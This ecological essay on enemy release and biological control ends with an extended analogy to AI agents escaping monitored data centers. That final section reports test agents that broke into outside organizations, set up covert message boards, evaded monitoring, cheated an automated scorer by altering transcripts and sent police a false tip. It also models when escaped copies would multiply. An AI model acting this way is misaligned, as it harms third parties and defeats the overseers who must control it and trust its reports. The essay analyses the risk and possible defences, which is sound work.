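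The last column gives successes as a share of all introductions with a known result, including those in which the agent died out. For weeds, only heavy impact counts as success. For insect pests worldwide, success means that farmers need other control methods occasionally or never. For Latin America, it means any significant reduction of the pest, which is easier to achieve.

Establishment is thus a poor guide to control. About two-thirds of releases against weeds establish, but fewer than a quarter of those have a heavy impact, or a little over half if medium and variable impacts are included. Success rates per weed are higher because people often release several agents against the same one, and two-thirds of the target weeds came under at least some control somewhere. Repeated releases do not guarantee full control, though. Lantana, a tropical American shrub, has been the target of 44 agent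 species worldwide, more than any other weed, but in India its introduced enemies have achieved only partial control.

Colautti and colleagues wrote in 2004 that 40 to 80 percent of agents fail to control their hosts, citing works from 1996 and 2002. *An Alternative Perspective for the Theory of Biological Control* gives newer figures: 62 percent of species released against weeds failed (277 of 449), as did 74 percent of those released against insects and other arthropods (1,764 of 2,384). The weed figure agrees with the catalogue, in which 172 of 449 agent species with known results had at least a medium or variable impact somewhere. The arthropod figure is probably too low, because it equals the 2,384 agent species in BIOCAT minus the 620 successful introductions. A wasp that succeeded in five countries counts as five introductions, so fewer than 620 species can have succeeded.

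How successful biological control in India appears depends on what reviewers count. By 2004, researchers had imported 166 natural enemies, of which 71 (43 percent) established. Muniappan and colleagues list 15 pests and weeds under excellent control by introduced enemies (their abstract says 16), nine under substantal control and four under partial control. This is a list of successes, so it does not give a success rate, and some of the enemies arrived by accident. For example, a wasp that suppresses the cotton mealybug arrived on its own in 2009, three years after the pest. Few researchers have measured the economic benefit, but one estimate for the papaya mealybug, which a Mexican wasp now controls, is $540 million to $1.34 billion.

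Panta and colleagues found that biological control agents more often had a heavy impact on perennial weeds, weeds of water and riverbanks, and plants that reproduce only vegetatively. Plants that reproduce only vegetatively may vary little genetically, so an insect that can attack one of them can attack most. For pests in general, *Predicting natural enemy efficacy in biological control using ex-ante analyses* reports little evidence that an agent's biological traits consistently predict success. Ecologists who attribute an invasion to enemy release therefore still can't predict which missing enemy would end it.

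### From control to cause

Successful biological control shows that an enemy can hold a pest down in the new range under the conditions of the release. It does not prove that the enemy's absence caused the outbreak, just as relieving a headache with aspirin does not prove that a lack of aspirin caused it. The enemy release hypothesis also requires that the enemy held the species down in its native range.

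A control agent's effect in the new range can differ from its effect at home because agents are introduced species themselves. Colautti and colleagues point out that an agent may benefit from whatever helps other introduced species succeed, including escape from its own enemies and competitors. This could make enemy release look more important than it was, as the earlier model of population growth, N* = K(1 − m/r), shows. Suppose a weed has K = 1,000 and r = 0.5. At home, parasitoids keep a beetle scarce, so it removes only 0.05 of the plants per year and the weed settles at 900. In the new range, without the beetle, the weed reaches 1,000. Researchers then release the beetle without its parasitoids, and it becomes abundant, removes 0.4 of the plants per year and reduces the weed to 200. An observer who saw this 80 percent decline might conclude that the beetle's absence explained most of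 the invasion, but it explained only the rise from 900 to 1,000.

There is some direct evidence that natural enemies keep biological control agents scarcer at home than they would otherwise be. Many candidate agents for weeds are rust fungi, which other fungi parasitize. Den Breeyen, Lange and Fowler (2022), in *Plant pathogens as introduced weed biological control agents*, describe a rust of moth plant, a South American vine, that was heavily parasitized in Argentina. Researchers studying a rust of the vine *Mikania micrantha* suggested that the rust might do better without the parasitic fungi common in its native range. Coffee leaf rust may have benefited in this way by accident. Both coffee and the rust come from Africa, and one explanation for the rust's severe outbreaks in Latin America is that it left its fungal enemies behind.

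How often this happens is uncertain, since the aphid-killing wasps that had escaped more of their own enemies did no better in North America. Agents can also gain new enemies. In India, four local parasitoids attack the gall fly released against Crofton weed, and eight attack a fly released against lantana, which may help explain why both weeds are only partly controlled. In Britain, researchers released a rust against Himalayan balsam in 2014, and three fungi that commonly live in the plant's leaves reduced the rust's impact and spore production. An agent's failure is therefore weak evidence against enemy release. The enemy may have limited the invader at home but died out after release, been poorly suited to the new climate, or met parasites that its home population did not have.

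Success proves even less about the cause of an invasion when the agent and the pest come from different native ranges. The main prickly pear in Australia, *Opuntia stricta*, comes from Florida and the West Indies, while the moth *Cactoblastis* comes from Argentina. The moth did not live in the cactus's native range, so it cannot have kept the cactus scarce there. Losing other enemies may still have helped the cactus in Australia, but the moth's success is not evidence that it did. Some practitioners deliberately seek such new associations because they expect the pest to have no defenses adapted to the agent. A wasp that researchers brought to India in 1963 to control two Asian moths is now a major enemy of the fall armyworm, an American moth that arrived there in 2018.

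The vedalia beetle comes closer to a real test of the hypothesis. The scale insect it eats was scarce in Australia with the beetle and abundant in California without it, declined when the beetle arrived, and increased again when DDT killed the beetles. But nobody kept beetles off scale insects in Australia to see whether they multiplied, and other enemies there could have kept the scale scarce. Researchers did run this kind of experiment on nodding thistle, and its native population grew much faster without the insects that eat its seeds. One of those insects, the weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus*, reduced the thistle in parts of North America, though it also attacked native thistles. The two thistle results together are better evidence of enemy release than either alone.

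### Rabbits and the myxoma virus

The most thorough record of a pest meeting a new enemy comes from rabbits in Australia. Settlers released European rabbits in Victoria in 1859, and by 1950 there were perhaps 600 million. That year scientists released the myxoma virus, which lives in wild rabbits of the Americas. It usually causes only a mild skin tumor in its original South American host, but it killed more than 99 percent of the European rabbits infected in the laboratory. Mosquitoes carried it across southeastern Australia within a few months, and by one rough estimate the rabbit population fell to about 100 million in two years. European rabbits had no history with the virus in Spain or Britain, so it was not an enemy they had escaped by moving to Australia.

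The virus and the rabbits then both evolved quickly. The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues infected laboratory rabbits with virus samples from the field and graded each strain by the percentage of rabbits it killed. Nearly all the early samples killed more than 99 percent. More than half of those from 1952 to 1955 killed between 70 and 95 percent, and such strains remained the most common for decades.

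These strains had an advantage because mosquitoes pick up the virus from the skin lesions of living rabbits. If the lesions become infectious on day 6, a rabbit that dies on day 11 can infect mosquitoes for five days, while one killed by a milder strain on day 23 can infect them for 17. The mildest strains did less well because their lesions contained less virus and the rabbits recovered sooner.

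The rabbits became more resistant at the same time. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers caught young wild rabbits after successive epidemics and infected them with one standard strain. It killed about 90 percent of rabbits from populations that had never been exposed to the disease, and about 25 percent of those whose ancestors had survived seven epidemics. Because the strain was always the same, the drop in deaths must have come from changes in the rabbits. Researchers later compared DNA from museum specimens and modern rabbits, and found that resistance had developed through many of the same immune genes in Australia, Britain and France.

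The virus did not go on becoming milder. Some strains from the 1990s killed almost all laboratory rabbits, which lack the wild rabbits' resistance, by causing their immune systems to collapse. Against resistant hosts, a virus has to be more aggressive to produce the same lesions. Purple loosestrife shows no sign of evolving similar resistance to its beetles, but selection on the rabbits was far stronger, since an epidemic that kills nine in ten leaves only the most resistant to breed. An enemy that ends an outbreak today may thus be less effective in fifty years, and its early success is poor evidence of how strongly it would limit a host that had lived with it for millennia.

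### Attacks on native species

The earliest harm from biological control came from generalist predators chosen with little or no testing. Van Lenteren and Bueno recount that planters brought the Indian mongoose to Jamaica in 1872 to eat rats in the sugar cane. The mongoose reduced the rats, but it also ate amphibians, reptiles and ground-nesting birds, and carried rabies. More recently, the harlequin ladybird, an Asian species that eats aphids and much else, has become established in ten Latin American countries. Native ladybirds reportedly declined in four of them after it arrived.

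Specialized insects can cause harm too, if the pest has native relatives. *Cactoblastis* was a good choice for Australia, which has no native cacti. In 1957 people released it on Caribbean islands to control native prickly pears that farmers considered weeds. By 1989 it had reached Florida, on its own or in shipments of nursery plants, and it now threatens native cacti there, including the critically endangered *Opuntia spinosissima*. The weevil *Rhinocyllus*, which North Americans released from the late 1960s against invasive thistles, also attacks several native thistles. Population models predict that it will reduce the growth of two of them, one of which, Pitcher's thistle, has legal protection as a threatened species. European surveys had already shown that the weevil developed on several genera of thistles, but researchers, concerned mainly with crops, tested only one native North American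 species, and only for feeding by adults.

Defenders of biological control reply that such releases belong to the past. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, reviewed 512 agents released against weeds and found no recorded damage to other plants from 91.6 percent of them. Only four agents (0.8 percent) damaged other plants severely enough to reduce a population. They also argue that doing nothing lets invasive weeds go on harming native plants.

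Five years later, Hinz and colleagues found more attacks. Of 457 weed agents released by 2008, 60 (13 percent) had attacked plants other than their targets in the field, and 42 of these had attacked native plants. Most cases were minor or temporary. In 44 percent of cases, the agent spread from the target weed to a related plant nearby but could not persist there alone. Another 33 percent were sustained attacks, in which the agent could persist without the target weed.

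Hinz and colleagues also found that testing had improved the record. The table follows changes in testing practice. Until 1960 researchers tested few plants besides crops, and from about 1990 they increasingly tested plants native to the region of release.

| | Released by 1960 | Released 1991–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that attacked other plants | 18.2% | 9.9% |
| Releases that led to such attacks | 14.8% | 5.3% |
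| Agents that sustained such attacks | 12% | 1% |

Chance could explain the fall in the first row (p = 0.061), but probably not those in the other rows. The newest agents have had less time to spread to other plants, and researchers have had less time to notice it, so part of the improvement may disappear. Hinz and colleagues also emphasize that monitoring after release is patchy.

The best evidence for host testing is that it was rarely wrong. Of 62 cases of unexpected attack, 58 involved plants that nobody had tested before the release. The other four involved plants that had passed the tests, and none caused significant harm. In 1997, Canadians released a weevil against houndstongue, a pasture weed, and it spread to a native relative. The attacks did not persist where houndstongue was absent, and models indicated that the native population could withstand them.

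### Gall flies, mice and hantavirus

Host tests cannot detect the harm that a biological control agent can cause while attacking only its target. In the 1970s researchers in North America released two European gall flies against spotted knapweed. The flies lay their eggs in the flower heads, where the plant forms galls around the larvae and produces fewer seeds. They attacked only knapweed and became extremely numerous, but for decades they hardly reduced it. Deer mice learned to open the flower heads and eat the larvae through the winter, when other food is scarce. Dean Pearson and Ragan Callaway found two to three times as many mice where the flies were abundant, and more than three times as many mice with antibodies to Sin Nombre virus, a hantavirus that can kill people. The mice also eat the seeds of native plants.

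The same thing happened with a seed-eating fly released in Australia against bitou bush, a South African shrub. Local parasitoids multiplied on the fly's larvae, and native seed-eating insects that share those parasitoids became scarcer. In Australia, as in North America, the agent did harm because it failed to control the weed. A specialist that suppresses its host runs short of food and becomes scarce, while one that barely affects its host can stay abundant and feed other animals indefinitely. Knapweed may have declined substantially about 30 years after the flies released against it became established, once its seeds in the soil ran down. Where it has declined, the mice should lose much of their extra food.

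By one widely cited count, biological control has at least partly controlled 226 insect pests and 57 weeds, and ten introductions have caused well-documented damage to native populations or ecosystems. The ten include the two knapweed flies and the bitou bush fly, but not *Cactoblastis* in Florida, where nobody released it deliberately, or the harlequin ladybird in Europe, where growers released it as a temporary treatment. The latest release in the count to cause a direct attack on a native species was in the 1960s, but indirect harm continued into the 1990s. To prevent indirect harm, researchers would have to predict how well an agent will control its target as well as what it will eat, and so far they have been much better at predicting its diet.

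## Would AI agents outside monitored data centers lack adapted enemies?

The argument for enemy release applies to anything that copies itself, alive or not, and reaches a region where less hinders its copying. Some AI researchers worry about software that would fit this description.

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, running commands and using websites and other software. The model is a set of files, called weights, that can run on any sufficiently powerful computer. Agents normally run in data centers where their developer can watch them and switch them off. The feared scenario is that an agent copies its weights to machines its developer does not control, obtains more machines, and runs more copies there. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analyzed this scenario, which it called "rogue replication", in 2024. According to PulseAugur's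 *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an automated summary, METR thought that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of such agents. METR still set no separate test threshold for the threat, preferring to measure how well agents adapt and act on their own in general.

Hardly anyone has compared this scenario with a biological invasion. The blog Unique Hazards (2023) likened the future web to an ecosystem taken over by an invasive species, but the invader is machine-made content that drives people off the open web. Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) compared the spread of agents to the Cambrian explosion, when animal life diversified some 500 million years ago. Neither mentions enemies, and nobody seems to have applied the enemy release hypothesis to AI agents. The comparison below is therefore only an analogy,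 and its evidence comes from plants and beetles, not software.

In a monitored data center, the counterparts of natural enemies are the developer's monitoring, retraining, access limits and shutdown. They resemble specialist enemies because the developer builds them around its own models. An agent outside would face cloud providers' abuse teams, payment and identity checks, security software, the police, and rival attackers who want the same machines. These resemble generalist enemies because they act against almost any intruder.

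### What an agent would leave behind

The first link, that the invader loses enemies on the way, holds almost by definition for an AI agent that leaves monitored data centers. A developer cannot read the output of a copy that runs on someone else's computers, retrain it or switch it off. Few plants lose so many enemies at once. Models with published weights are already in this position, although a person usually runs them and can stop them.

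The incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 were less extreme. Agents acted on outside systems, but the models kept running where their developers or testers had started them. In one test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

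Anthropic found a far lower rate in its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, about one in 23,500, Claude broke into the systems of three real organizations. The prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The two rates are not comparable, because the institute had opened the connection on purpose and most of Anthropic's runs probably never reached the internet. At one in 23,500, a million such runs would still produce about 43 break-ins. The more often developers run agents, the more chances the agents have to get out, just as larger groups of founders bring more of a species' rare parasites.

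### How much the home defenses did

The best-documented test of the home defenses is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and from each other. Some agents had discovered that they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages.

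OpenAI detected the activity several times, according to its technical report. The first message dates from May 12, and around May 26 an internal team saw agents using the board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed the tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had set up a new message board.

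Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the new board and some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were mostly looking for ways to cheat the test's automated scorer. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

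Shutdown is a very strong enemy, but it depends on somebody deciding to use it. Although the monitoring detected the agents more than once, people did not act decisively for weeks. Decisive action began in the first hours of July 20, when OpenAI's staff disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By July 25 the company had stopped running the main model altogether.

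Anthropic took longer to notice its own cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, which the first review had missed. The table also includes a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to a Philadelphia police website about an unsolved murder. Fortune reported the tip in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

| What agents did in 2026 | When | Who noticed, and when |
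|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system | January | Anthropic, in August |
| Three Claude models broke into three organizations | From April | Anthropic, on July 24 |
| OpenAI agents built their first message board | From May 12 | An OpenAI team, around May 26 |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, by July 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip | July 18 | Anthropic, which told the police on October 7 |
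| OpenAI agents took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems | July 19 | OpenAI, the same day |

The home defenses are probably better than these delays suggest. The hacking tests ran without some of the safeguards that protect released models, because the testers wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their normal safeguards would have detected or blocked the behavior. That is plausible, but each company is judging its own product. An ecologist would want to compare the same agents with and without the safeguards. OpenAI's dates also come from OpenAI alone, because the independent investigation did not cover detection and response.

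The home defenses have since become stronger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that recognizes attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In October, Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Each such improvement increases what an agent gains by running outside, unless the outside defenses improve as fast.

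### What agents have met outside

The analogy is most useful, and the evidence most mixed, for the third link, the claim that enemies in the new region do not replace the old ones. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion itself, with a system that uses language models to pick out suspicious patterns in its security logs. The company did not know which model the attacker was using or that the attacker was another company's test, but its staff still closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. In this respect the company resembled a good generalist enemy, which does not need to recognize its prey to attack it.

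How much this helped end the attack is uncertain. Hugging Face later estimated that the agents had spent about two and a half days inside its systems, according to skybrian's forum post *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. For comparison, the security company Mandiant found that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 11 days in 2024, when most intruders were people. But many of the agents' runs stopped early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. The attack may have faded partly because the agents ran out of time.

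Other victims had much weaker defenses. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations in its first review, and neither had noticed the break-ins, although the agents had used basic techniques against weak passwords and unprotected services. Only Anthropic discovered them, by reading its own agents' transcripts. It would have had no transcripts to read if the agents had been running on someone else's computers. This is the most direct evidence that agents would escape an important enemy, their developer's monitoring, by leaving its computers, even though that monitoring was slow.

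Automatic defenses sometimes acted quickly but still did not prevent harm. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after roughly an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the agent used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. The Philadelphia police website marked the false murder tip as spam and never forwarded it, but the police department did not learn that an AI agent had sent it until Anthropic told them.

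Payment and identity checks seem to be a real but weakening obstacle. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the separate skills an agent would need to copy itself. The best model tested had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of 20 task groups. The models did worse at passing identity checks and at keeping copies running reliably. A year later, phone and payment checks delayed Mythos 5 in the PyPI incident but did not stop it from opening an account.

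Some places online have almost no defenders. In spring 2026, thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, took over an abandoned German wiki and used it as a bulletin board to trade answers to a timed test, according to a CNBC report quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (2026). The public heard of it only in September, although OpenAI had known for weeks. Once people knew what to look for, volunteers kept finding more such sites, as Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes, so the agents faced an enemy that had not existed a week earlier.

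There is little public evidence about the remaining enemies. Hugging Face reported its break-in to law enforcement, but police investigations usually take far longer than the few days the attack lasted. Criminals who take over a machine often remove other people's malware from it, so they might also remove an AI agent, but nobody seems to have documented a case. The record is also biased in the defenders' favor, because it omits agents that nobody noticed. Anthropic's first review missed one break-in, and the company became reasonably sure that there were no others as serious only after scanning about 481 million transcripts.

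### Hours, days and years

Introduced plants can take decades to regain their leaf-eating insects and centuries to regain their diseases. Software defenses can spread much faster, because a company that fixes a flaw can send the fix to every user at once. OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of the package store, about a flaw on July 6. JFrog had published a new version by July 28, when Willison (2026) linked to it, and the release notes list eight flaws credited to OpenAI. Anyone who installs that version is protected against attacks they never experienced.

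Conficker, a worm that spread between Windows computers, shows the limits of this advantage. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited on October 23, 2008, about four weeks before the worm appeared, but by January 2009 Conficker had infected several million machines. That month Microsoft added it to its free removal tool, and on February 12 the company announced a coalition with internet registries and security firms, which largely succeeded in cutting the worm off from its controllers. But in 2015 Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten studied the cleanup and found that nearly a million machines were still infected, long after the attackers had abandoned them.

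The specialist defense against Conficker existed before the worm did, and the organized response took about three months. Getting the defense onto every machine took longer, much as a plant's enemies can reach a continent without reaching every valley. A worm is fairly harmless without controllers, but a capable agent on a neglected machine that never received the defense might not need one.

An agent can also adapt faster than a worm or a beetle. When OpenAI blocked the agents' route through the package store on July 5 and 6, other agents had found a new one by July 8. On July 10 one agent posted 14 Hugging Face users' credentials on the message board, where the others could use them. On July 19 agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access, much as a cleared weed can regrow from seeds in the soil.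 Defenders can distribute a fix worldwide in hours, and agents that communicate can spread a discovery just as quickly.

Defenders can use AI as well. Hugging Face ran language models over more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, and ran it on its own machines. The filters had blocked a defender, just as a biological control agent can harm a non-target species. Developers could supply selected outside defenders with tools and access that suit their work, much as entomologists import a specialist enemy to control a pest. Anthropic did a little of this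 when it gave PyPI technical details for recognizing the malicious package.

### From fewer enemies to more copies

Agents could lose most of their enemies and still fail to multiply. A model in its developer's data center is more like a crop than a wild plant. The developer runs as many copies as it has use for, supplies the chips and electricity, and repairs the software when it breaks. Monitoring restricts what the copies do but hardly affects how many there are, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the July tests alone. So the second link, that enemies held the population down at home, does not hold in its original sense. An escaped agent would start from a few copies and would have to find its own chips and money, much as an introduced plant may have to manage without its pollinators. Conficker could run on an ordinary office computer, but the largest models need expensive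 specialized hardware, which is scarcer and whose owners watch it more closely.

The population model used earlier for plants shows when AI agents outside monitored data centers would spread. Suppose each copy could obtain enough money and hardware to start new copies at a rate r of 0.5 per month. If defenders found and removed copies at a rate m of 0.6 per month, the population would die out. If defenders' unfamiliarity with AI agents cut m to 0.2, the population would double about every 2.3 months until it ran short of hardware. But if lost support also reduced r to 0.15, the population would die out even with the slower defenders. Nobody knows the real values of r or m. The incidents of 2026 give some evidence about m, since they show how quickly people notice agents, but almost none about r, because none of those agents had to pay for its own computing.

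A low removal rate would also require agents that can stay hidden. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found them significantly weaker at tasks that required stealth, strategic judgment and anticipating an adversary than at other work. In *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, Vermes describes a METR study that expected unauthorized deployments of agents to become substantially more robust within months. The Hugging Face attack does not show how well agents can hide from people because, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, they rarely seemed motivated to. They did alter parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators checked, but they did so to fool the automated scorer. Defenders have thus succeeded so far against intruders that mostly were not hiding from them, which may reveal little about how they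 would fare against intruders that were.

The last link, an edge over native competitors, depends on who the competitors are. Agents have an edge over human criminals in that they work around the clock and in large numbers. OpenAI concludes from its own incident that defenders should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. But an escaped agent is at a disadvantage against the AI systems that defenders could use, and the disadvantage grows the longer it has been loose. Developers keep releasing better models, while the agent stays the same unless it can retrain itself, which takes a great deal of computing power. A weed, by contrast, keeps evolving after it arrives. The agent's disadvantage matters only where somebody uses the better models for defense, and nobody does that for an abandoned wiki or an unpatched office computer.

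Researchers could test part of this in a sealed copy of an ordinary company network, staffed by its usual defenders. They could run the same agent against it with and without the developer's monitoring, and have professional human hackers attack it too. If the defenders caught the hackers much sooner than the unmonitored agent, that would suggest that outside defenses are poorly adapted to AI agents. If they caught both equally fast, the agent would have escaped its old enemies without gaining an advantage over existing human intruders.
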